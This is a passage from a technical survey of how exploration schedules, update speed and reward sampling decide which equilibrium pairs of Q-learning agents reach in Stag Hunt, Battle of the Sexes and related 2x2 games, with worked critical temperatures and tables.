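Suppose agent 2 does not explore and always plays its best reply. While agent 2 hunts stag, agent 1's expected payoff is 3 from stag and 2 from hare. At temperature T, agent 1 hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)). Agent 2 keeps hunting stag until this probability falls to 0.6, which happens when exp(1/T) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The critical temperature is 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.47, nearly seven times that for two equal explorers.

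Agent 2, which never explores, abandons stag first. It switches to hare because agent 1's exploration makes stag fail too often. Just before the switch, agent 1 still values stag a full point above hare and tries hare only because it explores so much. After the switch, stag earns agent 1 nothing, and agent 1's probability of hunting stag drops from 60 to 35 percent. When agent 1 later stops exploring, it settles on hare as well.

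One agent exploring at a temperature above 2.47 for long enough produces this result, whatever schedule its partner follows. Even a partner that always hunts stag cannot keep agent 1's stag rate above 60 percent. Yang and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold, above which one agent's exploration removes the weaker equilibrium regardless of the other's temperature.

Most pairs of learners lie between the two extremes. I calculated the following values from the fold equations. Swapping the agents doesn't change them.

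| Agent 2's temperature | Agent 1's temperature at which stag disappears |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.363 | 0.363 |

A very small amount of exploration by agent 2 greatly reduces how much agent 1 can explore before the pair stops coordinating on stag. At a temperature of 0.05, agent 2 would choose hare only about once in 500 million rounds if its partner always hunted stag, yet this temperature nearly halves that limit. As agent 1's rate of hunting stag falls towards 60 percent, stag's advantage for agent 2 shrinks towards zero, and even a slight tendency to explore makes agent 2 choose hare more often. This lowers agent 1's payoff from stag, so agent 1 hunts it even less often.

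The figure of 2.47 is exact only for the smooth equations, where an agent's estimates for both actions keep up with its partner's behaviour. An ordinary Q-learner that never explores gets no new information about hare while it hunts stag. Suppose its estimate for hare is still 2, the payoff when its partner always hunted stag. It will then try hare as soon as its estimate for stag falls below 2. On average this happens when its partner hunts stag less than two thirds of the time, a threshold reached at a temperature of about 1.44. Hare pays only 1.83 at that point, so the agent may go back to stag, but the pair is already less stable than the equations predict.

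### Pareto Coordination and unlimited gains or losses

The jump is harmful in Stag Hunt because the risk-dominant equilibrium is the worse one. Leonardos and Piliouras compared Stag Hunt with a game they call Pareto Coordination, in which the risk-dominant equilibrium is better for both agents.

| Pareto Coordination | Agent 2: a1 | Agent 2: a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: a2** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.8 |

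The thresholds are 0.6 for agent 1 and about 0.64 for agent 2. Both are above one half, so the surface again has two separate pieces. In the simulations, agents that started at a1 moved to a2 and stayed there under every combination of schedules. If both agents explore equally, a1 disappears at a temperature of about 0.35. If only one agent explores, a1 disappears at about 1.70 when it is agent 1 and about 2.47 when it is agent 2. These temperatures are close to those in Stag Hunt, but here the agents gain from exploring, as Yang and colleagues intended.

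Theorem 4.1 of Leonardos and Piliouras shows that for any number M, however large, there is a game in which temporary exploration divides both agents' final payoffs by at least M, and another in which it multiplies them by at least M. The proof constructs two families of symmetric games. The table gives an agent's payoff for each combination of its own action and its partner's.

| Own action | Loss game, partner plays a1 | Loss game, partner plays a2 | Gain game, partner plays a1 | Gain game, partner plays a2 |
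|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2M | 0 | 2M | 1.5 |
| **a2** | 2M − 1 | 2 | 2M − 1 | 2 |

The loss game is a Stag Hunt with a1 as stag. With M = 1.5, the only difference from the usual table is that two hare hunters get 2 each instead of 1.5. With M = 100, two stag hunters get 200 each and two hare hunters still get 2. The switching threshold is 2/3 for every M. If the agents start out playing a1 with probabilities above 2/3 and explore only a little, they end at a1 and earn 2M each. If one of them explores enough, they end at a2 and earn 2 each.

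In the gain game, an agent that plays a1 alone gets 1.5 instead of 0. This lowers the threshold to 1/3 and makes a1 risk-dominant. If agents that start near a2 explore little, they now stay there and get 2. If they explore a lot, they move to a1 and get 2M. Whether exploration lowers or raises their final payoff therefore depends on the payoff for miscoordinating, even though neither agent receives that payoff at the end of a successful run.

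The critical temperatures do not depend on M either. In the loss game, two agents that explore equally leave the a1 equilibrium at a temperature of about 0.32, whether it pays them 3 or 200. Raising M adds the same amount to both of an agent's payoffs against a partner that plays a1, so the difference between those payoffs stays the same, and smooth Q-learning responds only to that difference. The theorem's losses can therefore grow without limit while exploration stays bounded, because the amount at stake at an equilibrium does not affect how much exploration makes the learners leave it.

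### Peaks that are too low or too short

If two agents in Stag Hunt explore at equal rates that peak at 0.35, they hunt stag 88 percent of the time at the peak and return to 100 percent afterwards. A slightly higher peak removes the stag resting point, but the agents also need time to move away from where it was. In the conference version of their paper, Leonardos and Piliouras count a run as exploratory if any agent's rate ever reaches its threshold. Taken literally, this includes a momentary rise, which could not change the outcome. The proof, however, assumes that the agents' rates stay above the threshold until the agents reach the new resting point.

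To see how long that takes, suppose both agents start at stag with estimates of 3 for stag and 2 for hare. Their temperatures immediately jump to a peak, stay there for a while and then drop straight to zero. The agents return to stag if both still rank it first at the drop, and end at hare if both rank hare first. The smooth equations give the following times for a learning rate of 0.01.

| Peak temperature of both agents | Updates of each estimate before hare ranks first |
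|---|---|
| 0.35 | never |
| 0.37 | 2,800 |
| 0.4 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 490 |
| 1 | 240 |
| no limit | 160 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the times are a tenth as long. Just above the critical exploration rate, the agents stay near the former stag resting point for a long time because the forces on them still almost cancel. A higher peak shortens this time, but not below 160 updates, since even against a partner that chooses at random, an agent needs time to learn that stag is no longer the better choice. A run of only 150 updates per estimate would therefore end at stag, however high the peak.

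Agents that start at stag therefore benefit when the exploration rate changes too fast for the theory to apply. They stay at stag, whereas a slower schedule with the same peak would move them to hare. The speed of the later decline matters much less. Once both agents rank hare first, they end at hare whether exploration stops at once or fades over a million rounds.

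## Battle of the Sexes: how the order and strength of exploration pick the winner, 2011 to 2022

Enough exploration always leads to hare in Stag Hunt, but heavy exploration doesn't settle the outcome of Battle of the Sexes by itself. A partner that acts randomly draws each agent towards its own favourite option, so the outcome depends on how each agent reduces its exploration afterwards.

### A surface without a gap

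Leonardos and Piliouras treat such games in the second case of their Theorem 4.2, where one switching threshold is above one half and the other is not. The thresholds in Battle of the Sexes are 2/3 for agent 2 and 0.4 for agent 1. Let x and y be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play a1. Whatever the two temperatures are, every quantal response equilibrium (QRE) then lies in one of three regions:

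- x < 0.5 and y < 0.4
- 0.5 < x < 2/3 and 0.4 < y < 0.5
- x > 2/3 and y > 0.5

The proof uses the same reasoning as for Stag Hunt. If agent 1 plays a1 more than half the time, agent 2 must play a1 more than 40 percent of the time. Agent 2 can then prefer either a2, in which case x is below 2/3, or a1, in which case x is above 2/3. If agent 1 plays a1 less than half the time, agent 2 must play a1 less than 40 percent of the time.

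Stag Hunt has no middle region, which is why its surface of resting points comes in two pieces. Here the middle region joins the other two at its corners. We can see this from the QRE conditions, which Kianercy and Galstyan had written with a separate temperature for each agent in 2011. For this payoff table they are

T1 ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2.5y − 1

T2 ln(y/(1 − y)) = 3x − 2

If agent 2 plays a1 exactly 40 percent of the time, agent 1 is indifferent and plays each action half the time at any temperature. Agent 2 then plays a1 40 percent of the time if its temperature, T2, is 0.5/ln 1.5, or 1.23, so the corner at x = 0.5 and y = 0.4 is a resting point at that temperature. By the same reasoning, the corner at x = 2/3 and y = 0.5 is a resting point when T1 = 0.25/ln 2, or 0.36.

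The surface is connected, so a pair of agents can move continuously from one equilibrium to the other. The table lists the resting points along one such route, where only one agent changes its temperature at a time.

| Step | T1 | T2 | Agent 1 plays a1 | Agent 2 plays a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start near a1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Agent 2 explores more | 0.1 | 2 | over 99% | 62% |
| Agent 1 explores more | 1 | 2 | 53% | 45% |
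| Agent 2 explores less | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 12% |
| Agent 1 explores less | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 2% |

If both agents now stop exploring, they stay at a2. Taking the steps in reverse order brings the pair back to a1.

Other routes do involve a jump. If both temperatures rise together from zero, the resting point near a1 vanishes at 0.514 and the pair jumps to the a2 side. The surface has two curves of such folds, one where the resting point near a1 disappears and one where the resting point near a2 does. Leonardos and Piliouras describe the surface as consistent with a cusp, where the two curves meet. By the equations above, the cusp is near T1 = 0.37 and T2 = 1.23. The route in the table avoids both folds by going around it.

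### One schedule for agent 1, two outcomes

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated Battle of the Sexes in the same way as Stag Hunt, with every combination of one-cycle and explore-then-exploit schedules. The agents could end at either equilibrium. In the comparison the paper highlights, agent 1 follows a one-cycle schedule in both runs, and switching agent 2 from one-cycle to explore-then-exploit changes the outcome. Exploration pushes the agents towards the a2 side of the surface, but they stay there in only one of the runs.

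Leonardos and Piliouras attribute this to the position of the middle region. The border between the basins of attraction of a1 and a2 passes through it, roughly along the line x + y = 1.07. Agents whose exploration takes them into this region may be on either side of the border when they start exploring less, so Leonardos and Piliouras call the outcome ambiguous in advance.

Given the payoffs and both agents' exploration schedules, the QRE equations predict which agent gets its preferred equilibrium, provided the temperatures change slowly. The critical rates and predictions below are calculated from these equations because Leonardos and Piliouras do not work them out in their paper.

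### When only one agent explores

Suppose the pair has settled on a1 and only agent 1 explores. Agent 2 always plays its best reply, which remains a1 as long as agent 1 plays a1 more than two thirds of the time. At temperature T1, agent 1 plays a1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5/T1)), because a1 pays 1.5 more than a2 against a partner that always plays a1. This probability falls to 2/3 when T1 rises to 1.5/ln 2, or about 2.16. Above that temperature, agent 2 switches to a2. Agent 1 then plays a1 less than half the time, and when it stops exploring, it settles on a2 too.

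Agent 1 can lose its favourite equilibrium, a1, by exploring alone, but it cannot get it back that way. Once the agents have settled on a2, agent 1 plays a1 less than half the time however much it explores, and agent 2 switches only if it sees a1 more than two thirds of the time.

The same holds for agent 2. If the pair is at a2 and only agent 2 explores, agent 1 keeps playing a2 until agent 2 plays a1 more than 40 percent of the time. This happens above T2 = 2/ln 1.5, or 4.93, and the pair then moves to a1. If the pair starts at a1, agent 2 plays a1 more than half the time at any temperature, which is enough to keep agent 1 at a1.

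Agent 2's limit is higher for two reasons. It loses 2 points by deviating from a2, while agent 1 loses 1.5 by deviating from a1, so agent 2 deviates less often at the same temperature. Agent 1 also tolerates more deviation before it switches, up to 40 percent of rounds compared with a third for agent 2.

### The first agent to stop gets its favourite

Both agents usually explore at the start of training. If both play nearly at random, agent 1's estimates are close to 0.75 for a1 and 0.5 for a2, and agent 2's are close to 0.5 and 1. If agent 1 stops exploring while agent 2 still plays at random, agent 1 settles on a1. Agent 2 then always gets 1 from a1 and 0 from a2, so it plays a1 once it stops exploring too. If agent 2 stops first, it settles on a2 and agent 1 follows. This argument also works for ε-greedy learners, since it only assumes that the partner plays at random.

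A short lead is enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 2's estimate for a1 overtakes its estimate for a2, on average, after each has been updated four times, which takes about eight rounds of random play. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 80 rounds.

If both agents stop exploring at the same moment, agent 1 plays a1, agent 2 plays a2, and both get nothing. Their estimates for these actions then fall until one of them switches. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's estimate for a1 drops from 0.75 to 0.49 in four rounds, below its 0.5 estimate for a2. Agent 2's estimate for a2 is still 0.66 at that point. Agent 1 switches to a2 in the fifth round, and the pair settles there.

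Gradual schedules work the same way, except that the partner does not have to be completely random. Suppose agent 1 slowly lowers its temperature from a very high level to zero while agent 2 keeps its temperature fixed. While agent 1 is still playing at random, a2 pays agent 2 half a point more than a1 does. If agent 2's temperature is above 1.23, this difference affects it so little that it plays a1 more than 40 percent of the time, and agent 1 drifts towards a1 as it cools. If agent 2's temperature is below 1.23, agent 1 drifts towards a2. If agent 2 cools instead, it reaches its favourite, a2, when agent 1's fixed temperature is above 0.36, and otherwise goes along with agent 1's preference for a1.

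Agent 2 has the advantage because it only needs agent 1's temperature to stay above 0.36 to win by cooling first, while agent 1 needs agent 2's to stay above 1.23. Agent 2 therefore wins when both cool together at equal temperatures. If they cool slowly in some other fixed proportion, agent 1 wins only when agent 2's temperature is more than about 3.35 times its own.

We can use this ratio to predict the results of whole schedules. Suppose agent 1 follows a one-cycle schedule whose temperature peaks at 1, and agent 2's temperature peaks at 5. If agent 2 also follows a one-cycle schedule, its temperature is five times agent 1's throughout the second half of the run, and the pair ends at a1. If agent 2 instead follows an explore-then-exploit schedule, its temperature has already fallen to half its peak by the middle of the run. It is therefore 2.5 times agent 1's during the second half, and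 the pair ends at a2.

When both agents' temperatures have the same peak, and it is high enough that the starting point doesn't affect the outcome, all four combinations of the two schedules end at a2, because agent 2's temperature is never more than twice agent 1's in the second half. Agent 1 can still keep a1 if the peaks are low. Suppose the pair starts at a1 and both temperatures peak at 0.6. If both agents follow one-cycle schedules, their temperatures peak together above the critical rate of 0.514, and the pair leaves a1. If agent 2 instead follows an explore-then-exploit schedule, its temperature has fallen to 0.3 when agent 1's reaches 0.6. The pair would then leave a1 only if agent 1's temperature exceeded 0.71, so it stays there. Agent 2 would have reached a2, the equilibrium it prefers, by exploring later, at the same time as agent 1.

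The advantage of stopping exploration first depends on what an agent learns from a random partner. In Battle of the Sexes, each agent learns to insist on its favourite, but in Chicken it learns to yield. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019) plotted the QRE surface of Chicken over two separate noise levels in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*. In their version, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

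Like Battle of the Sexes, Chicken has two pure equilibria, and each agent prefers a different one. The plot by Harré and colleagues also shows three resting points in one region of noise levels and one in another. But against a random partner, swerving has an average payoff of −0.5 and going straight has an average payoff of −4.5. The first agent to stop exploring therefore settles on swerving, and its partner, which explores longer, learns to go straight and gets the outcome it prefers.

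### How agent 1 can win by exploring more

Yang and colleagues give an example in which raising exploration helps the agent that does it, although one might infer from the lone-explorer calculation that it always hurts. Their game resembles Battle of the Sexes, with larger stakes for agent 1.

| Game from 2017 | Agent 2: a1 | Agent 2: a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a1** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: a2** | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

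Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because the product of the two agents' losses from deviating is 20 at each. Agent 1 switches to a1 when agent 2 plays a1 more than a third of the time, and agent 2 switches to a1 when agent 1 plays it more than two thirds of the time.

Agent 2's temperature stays at 2 throughout, while agent 1's starts at about 1. The pair begins near a2, with agent 1 playing a1 5 percent of the time and agent 2 playing it 14 percent. Agent 1's temperature then rises until only one resting point remains, and afterwards returns to 1. Agent 1 ends up playing a1 99.7 percent of the time, which is another case of hysteresis.

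Yang and colleagues use a peak temperature of 5 for agent 1 in the tax-policy version of the example. If both agents have a natural temperature of 1, a lasting 50 percent tax on agent 2's payoffs acts like a temperature of 2, and a temporary 80 percent tax on agent 1's payoffs acts like a temperature of 5. This peak is higher than necessary, because the resting point near a2 disappears once agent 1's temperature passes 1.51.

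The reversal happens because agent 2 keeps exploring. When agent 1 nearly always plays a2, agent 2 expects almost 4 points more from a2 than from a1, so at a temperature of 2 it plays a1 about 12 percent of the time. When agent 1 plays at random, the difference shrinks to 1 point, and agent 2 plays a1 about 38 percent of the time. That is above agent 1's threshold of one third, so a1 becomes the better action for agent 1.

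If agent 2's temperature were 1 instead, a difference of 1 point would hold its share of a1 to 27 percent. Agent 1 would still find a2 better, and no amount of exploration by agent 1 would bring the pair to a1. Agent 2's share reaches exactly one third at a temperature of 1.44. Yang and colleagues call this the inverting temperature and prove that such a value exists in every two-by-two coordination game where the agents prefer different equilibria in this way. In their notation for the payoff differences, it is

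(bY − aY) / (2 ln(aX/bX))

Here aX and bX are agent 1's losses from deviating alone at a1 and a2, and aY and bY are agent 2's. The formula assumes that agent 1 loses more by deviating from a1 than from a2.

For the usual Battle of the Sexes payoffs, the inverting temperature is 1.23, as found above. The next table shows what happens in this game when agent 2 holds its temperature fixed and agent 1 slowly raises its own.

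| Agent 2's temperature | Equilibrium that disappears | Agent 1's temperature when it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | a1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | a1 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | a2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | a2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | a2 | 0.04 |
| above 4.93 | a2 | already gone |

When agent 2's temperature is 1, exploring can only make agent 1 lose its preferred equilibrium. When agent 2's temperature is 2, agent 1 can reach that equilibrium by briefly raising its own temperature to just above 0.12, because agent 2 explores so much that agent 1 has only a weak incentive to keep playing a2. When agent 2's temperature is above 4.93, agent 1 can reach its preferred equilibrium without exploring.

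The agents must also stop exploring in the right order for the gain to last. Yang and colleagues lower agent 1's temperature to zero first, then agent 2's. If agent 2 stopped exploring while agent 1's temperature was still at its peak of 5, the pair would return to a2, because agent 1 would be playing a1 too rarely for agent 2 to prefer it.

Yang and colleagues count the move as an improvement because it raises the sum of the two payoffs. Over the example, agent 1's average payoff rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, while agent 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5. Once both agents have stopped exploring, agent 1 gets 10 and agent 2 gets 2, compared with 5 and 4 at the other equilibrium. Agent 2 would have no reason to agree to this unless agent 1 compensated it or the two could take turns.

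### Larger stakes and the square-root rule

Equal cooling led to the risk-dominant equilibrium in both main payoff tables. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that this does not hold for all coordination games, contrary to Turocy's 2005 conclusion. A chapter of Zhang's earlier thesis, *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (2012), gives the full argument and identifies the mistake. Turocy's proof relied on a condition stronger than risk dominance, namely that both switching thresholds lie on the same side of one half. Under that condition, the branch of resting points that starts at uniform play leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but when the thresholds lie on opposite sides, the result also depends on which agent has more at stake.

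Slow cooling at equal temperatures does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes. If all of agent 1's payoffs are multiplied by 4, it gets 6 at a1 and 4 at a2, while agent 2 still gets 1 and 2. The thresholds do not change, and a2 is still risk-dominant because its product of losses is 8, compared with 6 at a1. But if both agents cool slowly at equal temperatures, they end at a1.

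This happens for the same reason that the order of stopping matters. Quadrupling agent 1's payoffs has the same effect on its choices as dividing its temperature by 4. Agent 2's temperature is then effectively four times agent 1's, above the critical ratio of 3.35, so agent 1 commits to an action while agent 2 is still choosing almost at random. Risk dominance does not predict this effect because multiplying one agent's payoffs multiplies both of the products it compares by the same number.

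Zhang also considers the case in which one agent's payoffs are tiny compared with the other's. The agent with the small payoffs then has almost no influence, and the branch leads to the action the other agent would choose against a random partner.

For intermediate cases, Zhang and Hofbauer offer a rule of thumb that adds the square roots of the two agents' losses from deviating, instead of multiplying the losses. Under this rule, the branch reaches the equilibrium with the larger sum. In Battle of the Sexes, the sum is √1.5 + √1 = 2.22 at a1 and √1 + √2 = 2.41 at a2, so the rule selects a2. With agent 1's payoffs multiplied by 4, the sums are 3.45 and 3.41, so the rule selects a1.

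The rule is exact for a model that John Harsanyi proposed in 1973, in which an agent incurs a logarithmic penalty as the probability of either action approaches zero. For the Boltzmann rule it is a close approximation, giving a critical ratio of temperatures of 3.40, compared with 3.35 from the QRE equations. Zhang compared Harsanyi's model with five kinds of random noise, including normally distributed noise and the kind behind the Boltzmann rule. The dividing line between games that lead to a1 and games that lead to a2 hardly moved. The payoffs therefore matter much more than the form of the noise, at least when both agents have the same kind.

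Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, use "centroid-dominant" for the equilibrium that learners reach when they start from uniform play and do not explore. If this equilibrium is also risk-dominant, it must have the larger basin of attraction. In the usual Battle of the Sexes table, a2 is both centroid-dominant and risk-dominant. When agent 1's payoffs are four times as large, such learners reach a1 instead, again contrary to risk dominance.

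### Do aligned interests decide the case?

In their summary of Theorem 4.2, Leonardos and Piliouras write that the surface has a gap if both agents prefer the same equilibrium and is connected if they prefer different ones. This is true of all three games in their experiments but not in general, because an agent's threshold also depends on its payoffs when the two agents fail to match.

In the following game, agent 1 has its payoffs from Stag Hunt. Agent 2 gets 2 at a1, 1 at a2 and nothing otherwise.

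| Agents that agree | Agent 2: a1 | Agent 2: a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: a2** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1 |

Both agents prefer a1, but agent 1's threshold is 0.6 and agent 2's is 1/3. The surface is connected because these thresholds lie on opposite sides of one half. Smooth Q-learning behaves exactly as it does in Battle of the Sexes with the two action names swapped, because the differences between each agent's payoffs for its two actions are the same in both games.

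The order in which the agents stop exploring therefore has the same effect here. Against a random partner, agent 1 does better with a2 and agent 2 does better with a1. The pair ends at a1 if agent 2 stops exploring first, and at a2 if agent 1 does. At a2, each agent gets half of what it would have got at a1, even though their interests don't conflict.

The second game keeps agent 1's payoffs and gives agent 2 the ones it has in Battle of the Sexes.

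| Agents that disagree | Agent 2: a1 | Agent 2: a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: a2** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 2 |

Agent 1 prefers a1 and agent 2 prefers a2. The thresholds are 0.6 and 2/3, both above one half, so the surface has a gap. Enough exploration by either agent leads to a2, whatever schedule the other follows. Play switches from a1 to a2 at a temperature of 1.44 if only agent 1 explores, and at 2.47 if only agent 2 does. In Battle of the Sexes, agent 2 could never cause this switch by exploring alone. Agent 1 cannot preserve a1 by stopping its exploration first, because it also does better with a2 against a partner who plays at random.

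In an appendix, Leonardos and Piliouras use "alignment" in another sense, to mean that both agents' thresholds are on the same side of one half. Their summary is correct under that definition. Agents aligned in this sense would choose matching actions if each faced a partner that tossed a coin, but they can still disagree about which equilibrium is better.

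## Sampled rewards, update speed and larger games, 2020 to 2026

The critical temperatures calculated so far come from smooth equations, which replace each reward with its average. An ordinary Q-learner receives one reward at a time and updates only the action it just played. Both differences can change where a pair of agents ends up.

Chance matters most when the learning rate is large. Suppose two agents in Stag Hunt have settled at the stag resting point for T = 0.3, where each hunts stag 95 percent of the time. Their estimates are about 2.84 for stag and 1.97 for hare. The chance that an agent's next three stag hunts all fail is about 1 in 7,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, these failures cut its estimate for stag to 2.07 and its probability of hunting stag to 58 percent. The border between the two outcomes is at 70 percent, so if its partner also has bad luck before the agent recovers,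 the pair can switch to hare even though stag is stable at this temperature in the smooth equations. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same failures lower the probability only to 93 percent.

A small learning rate therefore averages out most of the luck. It does not make an agent update all its actions equally often.

### Estimates that lag behind

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, built a model that leaves out chance but keeps the unequal updates. In each round, the expected change in an estimate is

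α x(a) [expected payoff of a + γ × (highest current estimate) − Q(a)]

where x(a) is the agent's probability of playing action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values future rounds. Earlier sections left it out, which amounts to setting γ = 0. It has no effect in the smooth equations, because there it raises both estimates equally and the Boltzmann rule depends only on their difference.

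The older equations track two numbers, each agent's probability of playing the first action. The new model must track all four estimates, because two agents with the same probabilities can hold different estimates and so behave differently later.

Goll and colleagues compared both models with actual Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. With a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the smooth equations predict that the agents settle within a few hundred rounds, each cooperating about 23 percent of the time. When γ was 0, the Q-learners ended up near this point, although they took different paths.

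When γ was 0.8, the agents never settled. In one run, they started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and soon seemed to have learned to cooperate. After about two million rounds they stopped cooperating, and eventually they began to oscillate permanently. A run that started near even probabilities began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. The new model reproduces the long delays and the oscillations, though not their exact timing.

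The delays arise because an agent rarely updates its estimate for an action that it rarely plays. At one stage of these runs, agent 2 almost always defects and agent 1 cooperates about 27 percent of the time. Agent 2's estimates should then settle at about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, which would make it cooperate 22 percent of the time. But it cooperates so rarely that its estimate for cooperation takes tens of thousands of rounds to reach that level. Agent 2 then cooperates more, which raises agent 1's rewards for both actions, but agent 1's estimate for defection rises faster than its estimate for cooperation. Agent 1 almost stops cooperating, which lowers agent 2's rewards, and the two agents swap roles.

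At a temperature of 1, the oscillations appear once γ exceeds about 0.75. The long spells of apparent cooperation occurred when all estimates started around 0, but not when they started around 25, the most an agent could earn in discounted rewards. Goll and colleagues warn that researchers could easily mistake such a spell for an equilibrium, and recommend checking whether any estimates are still drifting.

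They also point out that several papers, including those by Kianercy and Galstyan and by Leonardos and Piliouras, use the smooth equations without mentioning this mismatch. Goll and colleagues did not test how much it affects the critical rates in Stag Hunt, but we can check. The resting points are the same in both models, so the stag resting point still disappears at T = 0.363. With a small learning rate and a discount factor of γ = 0, it also remains stable up to that temperature. A higher discount factor makes it unstable at a lower temperature.

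| Discount factor γ | Temperature at which stag becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |

If the partner starts to hunt stag slightly less often, the agent's future looks worse whatever it does next, so both its estimates should fall. But the agent mostly hunts stag, so it lowers the stag estimate first. Stag then looks worse than it is, and the agent hunts it less. Above the temperatures in the table, such disturbances grow, so for agents that value the future, the smooth equations overstate how much exploration a stag pair can survive. The hare resting point remains stable, but this calculation does not show whether the pair moves to hare or oscillates.

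### Learning in batches

The smooth equations describe some learners better than others. In batch Q-learning, an agent keeps its choice probabilities fixed for a number of rounds, averages the rewards from each action, and then updates its estimates. In a large batch it tries every action many times, so no estimate lags behind the others. According to Goll and colleagues, Wolfram Barfuss found that the equations agreed well with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not with smaller ones. The simulations by Leonardos and Piliouras resemble large-batch learning because their agents updated their estimates many times between changes of strategy.

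Random variation in smaller batches can favour a particular outcome. Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn studied this in 2023 with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents remember the previous round. Martucci and colleagues report that random variation between batches roughly doubled how often the agents ended up cooperating, compared with infinitely large batches.

### Changing strategy gradually

In 2017 Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel published a batch method called Decentralized Q-learning. At the end of each batch, an agent keeps its old strategy with a fixed probability, called inertia, and otherwise switches to the best reply it has just learned. Inertia prevents two agents from endlessly switching at the same time, each to the action the other has just abandoned.

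Martucci and colleagues modified this method in 2026 and called the result Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA. Each agent keeps two sets of estimates. It learns one set during the batch and chooses its actions with the other. At the end of the batch, unless inertia holds it back, it moves the estimates it acts on part of the way towards the ones it has learned:

acting estimate ← (1 − s) × acting estimate + s × learned estimate

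We call s the update speed. At s = 1, the agent adopts the learned estimates at once, as in the older method. At s = 0.01, it may need many batches to change its preferred action.

The agents use the ε-greedy rule with a constant ε. They account for their own future exploration when they estimate values, which is the purpose of the learning rule Expected SARSA. The method therefore searches for equilibria among ε-greedy strategies, where neither agent gains by changing its preferred action while both continue to explore. In Stag Hunt, preferring stag is such an equilibrium for both agents only when ε is below 0.8.

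Martucci and colleagues proved that their agents reach such an equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the batches are long enough. The proof works for any constant ε between 0 and 1, whereas the older method required a small ε. It covers weakly acyclic games, in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any combination of strategies by switching to best replies one at a time. Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes both qualify because two mismatched agents will match after one of them switches.

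### How update speed changes the outcome

The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach. To study this, Martucci and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent knows only whether both cooperated in the previous round. The All-Defect strategy always defects, while Grim Trigger cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation and otherwise defects. Over a range of discount factors, two agents playing All-Defect are in equilibrium, and so are two playing Grim Trigger. For example, suppose each agent's reward is 0.7 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. With ε = 0.1, both equilibria exist when the discount factor is between 0.43 and 0.99.

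The simplest case starts with one agent playing All-Defect and the other playing Grim Trigger. Each agent's best reply is the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on which agent switches first. When s = 1, only inertia determines who switches first, and each equilibrium is equally likely.

When s is very small, the outcome depends on the estimates. The two strategies differ only in what they do after mutual cooperation. Let d be how much more highly an agent values defecting than cooperating at that point. It is positive for the All-Defect agent and negative for the Grim Trigger agent. Each agent's d moves towards a target on the other side of zero, and the agent changes strategy when d crosses zero. If the targets are −g for the All-Defect agent and h for the Grim Trigger agent, the All-Defect agent switches first when

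(size of its d)/g < (size of the other agent's d)/h

An agent therefore switches early if its initial preference is weak or its target is far from zero. If the sizes of both initial preferences are uniformly distributed between zero and the same limit, the pair reaches Grim Trigger with probability g/(2h) when g is smaller than h, and 1 − h/(2g) otherwise.

Across all starting strategies, agents that update at full speed reach Grim Trigger in a quarter of runs. Martucci and colleagues proved that slower updating keeps this share between 1/16 and 3/4. In simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, slower updating raised it to roughly 60 percent for one choice of payoffs, discount factor and ε. Slower updating does not always help cooperation, since other payoffs make All-Defect's pull stronger. The simulations used exact values instead of sampled rewards, so they do not show how noise within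 a batch would change these shares.

The same calculation applies to Stag Hunt. Suppose agent 1 prefers stag and agent 2 prefers hare. Without exploration, agent 1 learns that stag's reward is 1.5 lower than hare's, while agent 2 learns that it is 1 higher. Agent 1's estimates therefore change faster, and it is more likely to switch first, which leaves both agents playing hare. The next table includes all four combinations of initial preferences, each equally likely.

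| ε | Runs ending at stag, s = 1 | Runs ending at stag, s close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 30% |

Within each row, exploration and the set of equilibria are the same, and only the update speed differs. Slow updating favours hare, as the product rule does, because an agent loses more by deviating alone from hare than by deviating alone from stag. When s = 1, the agents ignore the size of these losses and respond only to which action is better. Like the formula above, the table assumes that the initial differences between an agent's estimates are spread evenly. If the estimates were spread evenly instead, small differences would be more common, and the 40 percent in the second row would become 42.

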